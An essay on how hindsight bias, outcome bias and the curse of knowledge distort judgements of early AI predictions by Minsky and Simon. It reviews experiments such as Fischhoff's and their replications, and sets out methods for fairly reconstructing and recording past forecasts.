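# Hindsight Bias in Judging Past AI Predictions, and How to Reconstruct Earlier Researchers' Reasoning Fairly

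## Being wrong and being unreasonable

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. It was not, and writers on AI have quoted him ever since as an example of early over-optimism. But people who know how a prediction turned out tend to misjudge how sensible it was at the time. Psychologists call the main form of this error hindsight bias, and it affects any attempt to learn from what AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected.

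A reader can ask whether Minsky's 1967 prediction was false, unreasonable or overconfident. It was false if it did not come true, unreasonable if the evidence at the time did not support it, and overconfident if he claimed more certainty than that evidence allowed. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance should expect a dry day three times in ten, so one dry day does not make her forecast unreasonable. Someone who bets on a lottery number because of a dream, and wins, believed something true for no good reason. A person can also have decent grounds for thinking something likely and be wrong only in calling it certain.

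It is easy to judge whether Minsky's prediction came true. AGIRecord's *minsky-1967*, an unsigned entry in an online list of AI forecasts, takes a generation to be thirty years and marks the prediction as failed in 1997. One could dispute the thirty years, and "substantially" is vague, but the claim is false on any ordinary reading. Mitchell (2021) recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that when she received her PhD in 1990, twenty-three years after Minsky wrote, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

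Minsky's confidence is harder to assess, partly because the usual quotation leaves out the words that express it. Mitchell replaces the middle of the sentence with an ellipsis, and AGIRecord cuts the same words without marking the gap. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the full sentence. In the missing part, Minsky wrote "I am convinced" and said that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. That comes close to what people now call human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, though "few" allows for some exceptions. He had been more guarded six years earlier. Muehlhauser quotes him in 1961 as "very optimistic", but he said only that machines "may" surpass human beings in general intelligence within a lifetime.

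Minsky's *Computation* (1967) gives reasons both to doubt and to support his prediction. In the preface, he explained why nobody could yet write a systematic account of what computers can and cannot do. He thought that science lacked the tools to analyse such machines, and that methods were developing "much too rapidly" for anyone to interpolate usefully from the results. He therefore needed to explain why he was still convinced of where those results would lead in a generation. He also saw no reason to suppose that machines had any limitations "not shared by man". The absence of any known barrier supports the view that AI is possible, but it is very little evidence of when AI will be achieved.

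The prediction's failure does not directly show whether the belief was unreasonable. Minsky gave his grounds in the same passage: machines that played games and learned to play them, that handled abstract mathematical problems, and that dealt with expressions in ordinary language. Whether those achievements justified the expectation depends on how good they were, what else a researcher could have known in 1967, and how far one may extrapolate from them. Anyone who judges this today has knowledge that Minsky did not have.

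### How later knowledge distorts the judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning of it than it was before. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 puts Barack Obama's chance of winning the American presidency at 60 per cent. After he wins, she decides that his chances in August were at least 80 per cent. Her first figure is a foresight judgement, a probability given by someone who does not know the outcome. The bias is the difference between her two figures, at least 20 percentage points.

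Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision or an argument by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a man of 55 with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and people rate that decision more highly when they are told the man lived than when they are told he died. Hindsight bias cannot explain the difference, because the story states the odds and leaves readers no past probability to misjudge. Similarly, a historian might grant that human-level AI seemed to have an even chance in 1967 and still think less of Minsky's reasoning because his prediction failed.

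The third error needs no outcome at all. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave the name "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested to them, to the inability of better-informed people to ignore what they know when they predict the judgements of the less informed. A person selling a used car with a hidden fault may lower the price as if buyers could see the fault too. Camerer and his co-authors expressed the idea in a formula:

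E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

X is the quantity being forecast. For a simple event, it equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. I₀ is the less informed person's information, and I₁ is the better-informed person's, which includes everything in I₀ and more. The left-hand side is the better-informed person's estimate of what the less informed person would expect. The weight w measures the strength of the curse. Someone with w = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, as probability theory requires, and someone with w = 1 assumes that everybody else has it.

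Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence of 1967 supported a 40 per cent chance of AI within a generation, and that Minsky's "convinced" meant 90 per cent. He was then overconfident by 50 percentage points. A judge today knows that AI did not arrive within a generation, so E(X | I₁) is 0. If her w is one half, she will conclude that the old evidence supported only a 20 per cent chance. She will judge him overconfident by 70 points, 20 of which come from her own hindsight bias.

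In that example the extra knowledge is the outcome, so it is also a case of hindsight bias. But a modern reader knows more than the outcome. In explaining why AI proved difficult, for example, Mitchell points out that people underrate how hard it is for a machine to see, talk or walk through a crowd, because they do these things without noticing how much their brains are doing. Once readers have absorbed this point it seems obvious, and they can easily assume it was just as obvious to a programmer in 1967.

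Hindsight bias comes in more than one form. Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels:

- *Memory distortion* ("I said it would happen"): people misremember their own earlier judgement.
- *Inevitability* ("It had to happen"): they come to believe that the circumstances permitted no other result.
- *Foreseeability* ("I knew it would happen"): they credit themselves with the ability to have seen it coming.

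Roese and Vohs stack the levels in that order and say that beliefs at the upper levels can influence those below, though they concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. All three levels matter for the history of AI. Memory distortion is a reason for caution with interviews in which the pioneers look back. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky recalled thinking around 1970 that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981. The recollection may be accurate, but it fits poorly with the prediction "within a generation".

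Roese and Vohs report that the better a story explains how events led to an outcome, the stronger the hindsight bias, because a coherent story makes the outcome seem inevitable. When people also see the outcome as foreseeable, they blame those who didn't foresee it. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the predictions that came out of the first AI conference, opens with this combination, saying that people are convinced the past could not have gone differently and that those who lived through it should have realised as much.

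### AI from 1956 to 2026

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. For about eight weeks, mathematicians and computer scientists explored John McCarthy's conjecture, from his proposal for the meeting, that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence once someone had described it precisely enough. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes two camps that emerged in the years around the workshop. Symbolic AI, dominant until the 1980s, built intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. Its researchers often tested programs in toy domains, which were small, fully specified worlds such as the table of blocks that the program SHRDLU rearranged on typed instructions. The other camp worked on neural networks, which learn from examples.

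In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government stopped funding the work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had narrow limits. A 1973 report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI at all but two universities, and American military funding also fell. Many histories call this period the first "AI winter", though Muehlhauser found that they disagree about when it began. Expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's rules for one narrow job, revived investment in the early 1980s. They failed in situations their developers had not foreseen, and the market for them crashed late in the decade.

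Neural networks became popular again when the web supplied data and graphics chips supplied computing power. In 2012 a network named AlexNet had an error rate of 15 per cent in an image-recognition contest, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

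### What people do with the record

People care how reasonable Minsky was in 1967 mainly because they use his forecast to decide how far to trust forecasts now. Muehlhauser began his study after encountering the view that AI has often been over-hyped, and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Mitchell argued along these lines in 2021. She quoted Minsky's prediction alongside similar ones from his contemporaries, described the AI winters, and judged that the cycle of optimism and disappointment was likely to continue.

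The record can also support the opposite conclusion. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes attending a 2015 conference as a journalist and leaving worried that a charitable movement was becoming absorbed in speculation about a technology that did not exist. Eleven years later, he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. He now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy and places much more trust in the people who were predicting transformative AI back then, a rule he describes as blunt. He blames himself for dismissing the possibility in 2015, not for failing to adopt their forecasts, so his error was overconfidence.

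Mitchell and Matthews both use the record of past forecasts to judge how much credence present ones deserve, which is reasonable in principle. Baron and Hershey compare this kind of inference to drawing cards from a deck, where each card gives some evidence of the proportion that are red. The inference needs a series of similar cases, since we learn little from one card and nothing from cards in another deck. Few such cases exist from early AI. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted into groups contains only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Whether a forecast about hand-written rules is similar enough to one about neural networks depends on why the older forecast failed. If Minsky reasoned badly from the evidence he had, forecasters who reason the same way today deserve the same distrust. If he reasoned well and was still wrong, his failure shows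 how uncertain such forecasts are, which is as much a reason to doubt confident pessimists as confident optimists.

Roese and Vohs make a related distinction using the case of a doctor who missed a tumour on an X-ray that looked normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour plainly. A physician treating the patient now should use the later X-ray, but it is unfair to judge the first doctor by what only that X-ray could reveal. Knowledge of how AI developed is likewise a proper guide to present decisions, but it leads to error when someone uses it to judge people who didn't have it.

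A fair assessment of an old forecast starts with the forecaster's original words. The assessor then lists the facts, results and arguments the forecaster could have known, with the date each became available, and checks whether that evidence supported the forecast and the confidence attached to it. The next step is to compare the forecaster with contemporaries who had much the same evidence, including critics. The assessor uses the outcome only to judge whether the prediction came true, not whether it was reasonable.

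## What experiments show about hindsight bias and its remedies

An assessor who knows how a forecast turned out may try to ignore the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff ran three experiments to test whether people can do this. His paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) started the research on hindsight bias, and psychologists still reuse its materials.

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to succeed. The Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000, but they were brave and the ground suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to the plains, where enemies ran away, and their officers became cautious only after "sharp reverses". One group of students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read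 the same passage with a final sentence added that presented one of the four outcomes as true. The British won, so three of these groups read a false outcome, but Fischhoff had picked a war obscure enough that they would not notice.

Each figure in the table is the average estimate from a group of 20 students.

| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
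|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients, which gave him 24 comparisons in all. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more probable than students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was 23.4 points, for the British victory. Only 2.1 per cent of the students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 per cent, so a person can show this bias while believing that things might have gone differently.

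Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. They rated how relevant each statement in the passage was on a seven-point scale. The remark about officers learning caution scored 5.78 among students who had read that the British won, 4.28 among those who had read no outcome, and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. For a historian of AI, this effect may matter more than the shift in the probabilities. A reader who knows that symbolic AI stalled may notice the early signs of trouble in 1960s papers and overlook the signs of progress that impressed people then.

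Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be justified, because the outcome is evidence. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like the one being judged, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge can reasonably raise his estimate of their chances above 50 per cent. He would be wrong to think he would have given the higher figure before he heard the news.

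In the second experiment, Fischhoff tested for that mistake by giving eighty students the passages with outcomes attached and telling them to respond as if they had never learned the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had not known. The instruction may have reduced the bias slightly, but the difference from 10.8 points was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, students had to guess how students at other universities who did not know the outcome had answered, and the excess was 8.7 points. This task comes closest to judging Minsky, since a modern reader has to work out what somebody else could reasonably have believed. Students who knew the outcome also gave more reasons for their answers than students who did not, so a long list of reasons does not show that a judgement is free of the bias.

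The effect was uneven in the second experiment. Students who had read that the British won put the probability of a British victory at 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent among students who were not told the outcome. For two of the war's other outcomes, students told that the outcome had happened gave it a lower probability than uninformed students did. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error. That is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group, but such small groups are also a reason not to treat the large figures in the table as typical.

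### Two ways of measuring the bias

Fischhoff's second and third experiments used what psychologists now call the hypothetical design. One group answers without knowing the outcome, another learns the outcome and answers as if they didn't know it, and the bias is the difference between the groups' average answers. This design can show that a group is biased, but not which of its members are.

In the memory design, people make an estimate, learn what happened, and then try to recall their estimate. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used this design when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened,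 and lower ones for events they believed had not. The finding about events believed not to have happened is relevant to early AI, where the outcome in question did not happen.

A modern reader of Minsky's 1967 prediction is like a participant in the informed group of a hypothetical-design experiment. Minsky, recalling in the 1990s what he had thought around 1970, was like a participant in a memory-design experiment, except that nobody had written down his first answer for comparison.

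Hindsight bias also affects judgments of when something became clear. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, describe experiments in which a blurred picture gradually comes into focus. Once people knew what the picture showed, they thought that they and others had been able to recognise it much earlier than they really could. Other researchers found a similar error in judgments of when the solution to an anagram became obvious. Historians of AI face this problem whenever they ask when the limits of a method became apparent.

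### How well the findings hold up

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and again found the bias, with an average size of d = 0.60. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73 per cent of people who don't.

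In the same project, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, this time with 608 people. The original participants read about scientific studies, such as one testing whether a female rat would behave like a mother after being injected with a mother rat's blood. Participants who were told a result thought it more probable, and more likely to recur, than those who were not. Chen's team found a somewhat smaller effect, d = 0.40, for predictions about what would happen next. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to researchers' expectations about results, though its participants were not judging anyone's forecast.

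In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, a Brazilian team (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, with 431 people, but found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, in an analysis they call exploratory, they got an effect size of d = 0.12, which means the average informed person scores higher than only about 55 per cent of uninformed people. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint.

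The replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failures. The failures are the Brazilian paper and a 2024 work by Pinto. Both extend Fischhoff's experiment to depressive symptoms, and they report their main result in almost the same words. The two entries may well describe the same participants. The atlas doesn't show whether they do, but it would be unwise to count them as two independent failures.

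An older paper, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), combined 122 studies and also found a modest effect, with an overall correlation of 0.17. This corresponds to a d of roughly 0.35 when the groups are of equal size. The bias varied with people's familiarity with the task and was unusually large in studies that used "almanac" questions about facts and figures. Together, these results make it likely that the bias is real, but they leave its size in any particular case very uncertain.

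Hindsight bias sometimes reverses, so that people judge an outcome less foreseeable or inevitable once they know it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), 46 younger and 45 older adults heard 16 everyday stories, first without endings and then with them. Each time, they rated how foreseeable and how inevitable the ending was on a scale from 0 to 100. After they heard the endings, their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and their inevitability ratings by 8.5. But when the same people tried to recall what they had expected, their answers moved 7.2 points towards the actual ending, which is the usual direction of hindsight bias.

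Groß and Bayen suggest that the listeners had trouble explaining the endings because the stories supplied no reasons for them. The falls were larger for bad endings, which fits this suggestion, since most listeners had expected things to go well. The second time, no set of stories was left without endings for comparison, so part of the change could come from answering twice. The exception is unlikely to help people who write about early AI, because explanations of why it failed are plentiful and a reader usually meets them together with the failed prediction.

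### Outcome bias in a larger sample

Baron and Hershey's original experiment on outcome bias had only 20 participants, each of whom judged many versions of the same medical decisions. Some noticed the repetition and deliberately repeated their ratings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) therefore gave each of 692 people only one version of the story about the man with the heart condition. Either the man or his physician decided on the operation, and it either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8 per cent risk of death, before rating the decision.

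People rated the decision much more highly when the operation succeeded. The effect was d = 0.77 in one of the two comparisons (patient or physician) and d = 1.1 in the other. Baron and Hershey's figures ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, but these came from repeated ratings by the same people, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Participants who knew the operation had failed also differed from the rest in how responsible they held the decision-maker and in whether they thought most people would have made the same choice.

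Aiyer and colleagues also looked separately at people who said that one should not take the outcome into account. These people still showed the bias (d = 0.64), so holding that view did not prevent it. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08, but the whole interval is above zero.

### Remedies

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the field he started, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias "has no discernible effect", but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Blank, Musch and Pohl are slightly more optimistic. They report that warnings have had limited success and that other methods sometimes do better, though reducing the bias by much usually takes great effort.

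The remedy psychologists recommend most often is to think of reasons why events might have turned out differently. Several earlier experiments found that this reduces the bias without eliminating it, but Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that it can also do harm. They gave students Fischhoff's passage on the Gurkha war and named one side as the winner. Some of the students then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

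In their second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability of victory for one side. Those who did not know the outcome gave an average of 48.3 per cent. Those who knew that this side had won were asked what they would have thought without knowing. They gave an average of 58.2 per cent if they listed no alternatives, 54.3 per cent if they listed two, and 68.0 per cent if they had to list ten. Trying to think of ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias, from about 10 points to about 20.

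Sanna and his co-authors explain this by how hard the task felt. Students asked for ten alternatives came up with nearly nine on average, but they found it difficult and apparently concluded that there weren't many ways the war could have gone differently. The harder they said the task was, the more probable they thought the actual outcome. Someone who tries to think of ten ways symbolic AI could have led to human-level AI by 1997 will probably run out after three or four. She may take this as a sign that the approach never had a chance, but it may only show that alternative histories are hard to imagine.

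The evidence for listing just two alternatives is weaker. Sanna and colleagues found no significant hindsight bias among students who did this, but those students also did not differ significantly from students who listed nothing. In the first experiment, students who listed two alternatives in effect gave the winning side a 55.3 per cent chance, while students who did not know the outcome gave it 44.8 per cent. That gap is about as large as Fischhoff's average. Each group had around 20 students, so the experiments could easily have missed a real difference. A short list is clearly safer than a long one, but these experiments do not show that it removes the bias.

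Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested a simpler remedy, removing the outcome from the text. Ninety people recruited from psychology courses read short stories with two possible outcomes. In one story, scientists treated a hurricane with a chemical, and it became either stronger or weaker. The researchers explained hindsight bias to everyone at the start and told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

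People gave the outcome an average probability of 58.85 per cent when it appeared on the page and 49.83 per cent when they had not seen it, so the explanation and the instruction had not prevented the bias. The same people then read the story again on a new page, which left out the outcome and asked them not to use what they had read earlier. Their average fell to 49.22 per cent, almost the same as the average among people who had never known the outcome. Each participant also judged another story in the reverse order. There the average rose from 49.83 to 62.79 per cent once the outcome appeared, even though participants had given their own uninformed estimates moments before.

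About two weeks later, 64 of the participants returned and answered again, with no outcomes on the page. They gave the outcome 54.22 per cent where they had last answered without it in view, and 63.16 per cent where they had last answered with it in view. The benefit therefore partly lasted, but it was incomplete, because stories that people said were new to them averaged only 42.96 per cent. Confidence in one's memory did not help either, since estimates were highest when people said they remembered their earlier answers exactly, at 24.6 points above those for new stories.

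The most encouraging figure, 50 per cent, is hard to interpret because people also give that answer when they have no idea which of two outcomes will occur. Participants who were trying to appear uninfluenced may have moved their estimates towards an even split, and the averages cannot show whether they had recovered the view they would have held without knowing the outcome. A stricter test would use a forecast whose evidence pointed to 20 or 80 per cent.

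### Why outcome knowledge is hard to set aside

The most prominent explanations of hindsight bias attribute it to memory, and they do not easily explain the fall to 49.22 per cent. Fischhoff thought that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about an event, and so have trouble returning to their earlier state of mind. He compared looking back to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turnings that face someone at the entrance. Two later models, SARA and RAFT, describe in more detail how an outcome might change what people remember. Roese and Vohs explain that new information strengthens the memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive. In one experiment they cite, people who learned whether a company's shares had risen or fallen then had thoughts about the company that mostly matched the result.

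According to Salmen and colleagues, such theories imply that people who have learned an outcome should stay biased whether or not the next page shows it. They propose a pragmatic explanation instead: participants treat the experiment as a kind of conversation. If the experimenter prints the outcome beside the question, it seems relevant to participants, even when they are asked to disregard it. When the outcome no longer appears, they infer that a different answer is now appropriate. Over the following weeks, they come to remember their last answer and believe it.

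This explains the quick reversal well, but it is less convincing for the students who misremembered their estimates about Nixon's trips, because they were asked only to recall what they had said. Memory also appears to play a part in Groß and Bayen's results. The older adults' recollections moved further towards the endings than the younger adults' did, and among the older adults the shift was greater in those who could remember fewer of the stories. We would expect this if people fill gaps in their memory with what they know now. Blank, Musch and Pohl think several processes are at work and no single theory covers them all.

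The disagreement affects which remedies are likely to work. If the bias is mostly a response to how the question is asked, a well-designed form will do much to prevent it, but if the outcome has changed what a person remembers and notices, leaving it off the page will help less. Salmen's participants had to set aside only a single sentence they had read a few minutes earlier. Someone who has studied the history of AI for years has to set aside far more than the outcome, so the memory-based explanations probably fit her situation better.

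### Working rules

None of these studies tested people judging technical forecasts that were decades old. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, who spent a short time on unfamiliar stories. An expert on early AI might be more biased than they were, because she has absorbed the standard explanations of its failure, or less so, because she knows the old evidence in detail. The experiments therefore cannot supply a correction, such as adding ten points to one's estimate of how likely a failed prediction once was. They do support some rules for how to work:

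- Estimate how strongly the evidence supported the forecast from a page that contains the evidence and no outcome. If possible, ask someone who does not know what happened. An instruction to ignore the outcome is a poor substitute, and there is similar reason for doubt about language models told to ignore later knowledge.
- Record how important each piece of evidence seems at the same time as the probability, and do both before reading any later account of why the forecast failed.
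- Describe one or two specific ways in which events could have gone differently, and then stop. Difficulty in thinking of more is not evidence that the outcome was inevitable.
- Prefer a document written at the time to anyone's later recollection, however confident the person is.
- Grade the forecaster's reasoning before looking up the result, even if you are sure that the result would not affect the grade.

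## Establish what was actually predicted

Modern readers usually encounter an old AI prediction as a single sentence copied from one book or website to another, and the copying introduces errors. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the originals of many forecasts and often found that secondary sources disagreed with them. He himself misquotes a 1970 magazine, writing that a machine "will be able to" educate itself where the magazine has "will begin to". That error is harmless, but others change the date, deadline or meaning of a claim, so the assessor judges something the forecaster never said.

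The first step is to find the text where the words first appeared and to read the pages around them. The assessor then fills in a record, copying the original words wherever possible:

- *Speaker*, and who wrote the words down. A forecaster's own book is better evidence than a journalist's account of a conversation.
- *Date* of the claim itself, which may be years earlier than the edition people cite.
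- *Audience*, and the question the forecaster was answering.
- *Exact claim*, with a note of any other reading the words allow.
- *Type* of prediction (there are four, described below).
- *Deadline* as the forecaster gave it, before anyone converts "a generation" into a year.
- *Conditions*, such as funding or effort, that had to hold first.
- *Stated confidence*, in the forecaster's words. "None stated" is an acceptable entry.
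- *Disputes* over whether the quotation is genuine.
- *Other statements* by the same person from around the same time.

The record omits how the prediction turned out, because people judge a forecast differently when they can see the outcome.

Many entries will be vague or empty. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. The attempt yielded little, partly for this reason. A 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year is hard to check because it is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count.

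Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time was well calibrated if she gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if she gave each one 90 per cent. Words such as "likely" don't settle which she was, because people use them for very different probabilities. It is best to record the original word first and label any later conversion into a percentage as a guess. A vague forecast can still be judged false if it is false on every reasonable reading.

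### Four types of prediction

In *AI prediction case study 1*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they sort these statements into four types:

- A *timeline* gives a date for a milestone. One example is the claim that an AI will pass the Turing test, by conversing in writing as a person would, by 2000.
- A *scenario* describes what will follow if certain conditions hold. One example is the claim that many people will lose their jobs if a human-level AI proves cheap to operate and easy to duplicate.
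- A *plan* is a claim that a particular course of action will succeed if someone takes it, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- An *issue* is a problem facing some or all approaches, such as the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. The authors put general statements about the whole field in this group too.

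A timeline fails if the milestone has not arrived by the predicted date. With a plan, the author predicts only what will happen if someone carries it out, so the assessor has to find out whether anyone did, and whether they had the people, money and time the author asked for. If nobody tried, the prediction is untested. If somebody tried and fell short, the author may have been wrong about the method or only about how much work it would take. This distinction matters for the Dartmouth workshop proposal, the field's founding document, which Armstrong and his co-authors class as a plan.

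Conditions can also make a forecast almost impossible to refute. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) quotes Minsky on when people would be able to hold a reasonable conversation with a machine. Minsky thought it might be possible in ten years, or in five with hard work, but "if we loaf, we may never have it". He put "may" in every clause and didn't say how much work would count as hard, so almost nothing that happened by 1974 could have proved him wrong.

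### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most frequently quoted early AI forecasts, but sources give different dates and cite different books for it. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in the same online list as Minsky's 1967 forecast, dates it to 1965, sets the deadline at 1985 and cites *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. A blog post, *This week in The History of AI*, cites *The New Science of Management Decision* instead.

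An annotated reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, treats the two titles as the same book, so 1965 is probably the date of a later edition. The prediction was false by either deadline. But anyone who dates the prediction to 1965 when listing the evidence Simon had will credit him with five years of results he had not seen.

The online entry also leaves out the surrounding passage, in which Simon was discussing the jobs people would have twenty years later. The famous sentence starts with "Technologically", and the next starts with "Economically". Economically, he thought, people would keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving without a set procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

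People can have a comparative advantage in a task that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other tasks. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes an illustration from another essay that Simon published in 1960. In it, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time therefore saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A firm with limited computer time will use it for bookkeeping and keep employing stenographers, even though the computer takes dictation faster than they do.

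Simon expected people to go on working, and he described the jobs they would do. Without that context, the quotation sounds like a prediction that machines would have taken everyone's job by 1980. The full passage combines a timeline for what machines would be able to do with a scenario for how employers would then divide up the work.

The two parts should be judged separately. Langlois thinks the predictions about work in Simon's other 1960 essay hold up remarkably well. That does not quite show that the scenario was right, since people in 1980 kept many of these jobs because no machine could do them at all, not because machines were more useful for other work.

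### Explaining a bold claim away

Muehlhauser also concludes from the passage that it isn't clear Simon had anything like human-level AI in mind, since Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas. This does not follow, because comparative advantage would leave people with work even if machines did everything better. Simon's appeal to it therefore does not weaken his prediction. He called his projection of future occupations "armchair analysis", but he did not apply that label to his sentence about what machines would be capable of.

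Simon's boldness is plainer in his other 1960 essay. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought machines would replace people's brains much sooner than their eyes, hands and legs. As for duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information, he wrote that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade".

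A better reason for caution is that Simon wrote "machines", in the plural. He may have meant many specialised devices, one for each kind of work, rather than a single human-level AI. On either reading, he was claiming that by about 1980, for every kind of human work, there would be a machine that could do it.

Langlois is more charitable than Muehlhauser. After quoting the forecast about the brain, he asks whether Simon was wrong, and replies that the language of "prediction" and "duplication" "obscures the real issues". He takes the real issues to be that brains and computers have different designs, and that economics determines which machines people build. But Simon did make a prediction, with a deadline. "Duplicating" is a loose word, and it is fair to give it the most sensible meaning, but the claim is not modest under any reasonable one. Explaining the prediction away leaves nothing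 to assess and credits Simon with caution he did not show.

### Minsky in *Life* magazine

Simon's prediction is authentic but hard to interpret, whereas Minsky denied making a well-known prediction whose meaning is clear. The 20 November issue of Life (1970) carried an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Minsky had recently told him that there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, and within months its powers would be "incalculable".

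Muehlhauser collected the evidence against this quotation. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky objected in writing. McCorduck describes a long rebuttal in which he denied the quotations attributed to him, and Crevier says Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal and lists its whereabouts as an open question. In the interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

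Minsky's early denial deserves some weight because he made it before anyone knew whether three to eight years would be long enough. But he might have written the same letter if he had talked loosely to a reporter and regretted it.

Darrach opened his article with a scene he claimed to have watched, in which Shakey rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into one room after another until it finds a platform with a block on it, pushes a ramp into place, drives up and knocks the block off. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told McCorduck that the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or "completely out of context".

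If Raphael was right, Darrach invented an event, and he could easily have invented or embellished a quotation too. But Raphael could speak with authority only about what happened at Stanford, and Minsky worked at MIT. Raphael was also defending colleagues whom the article had embarrassed.

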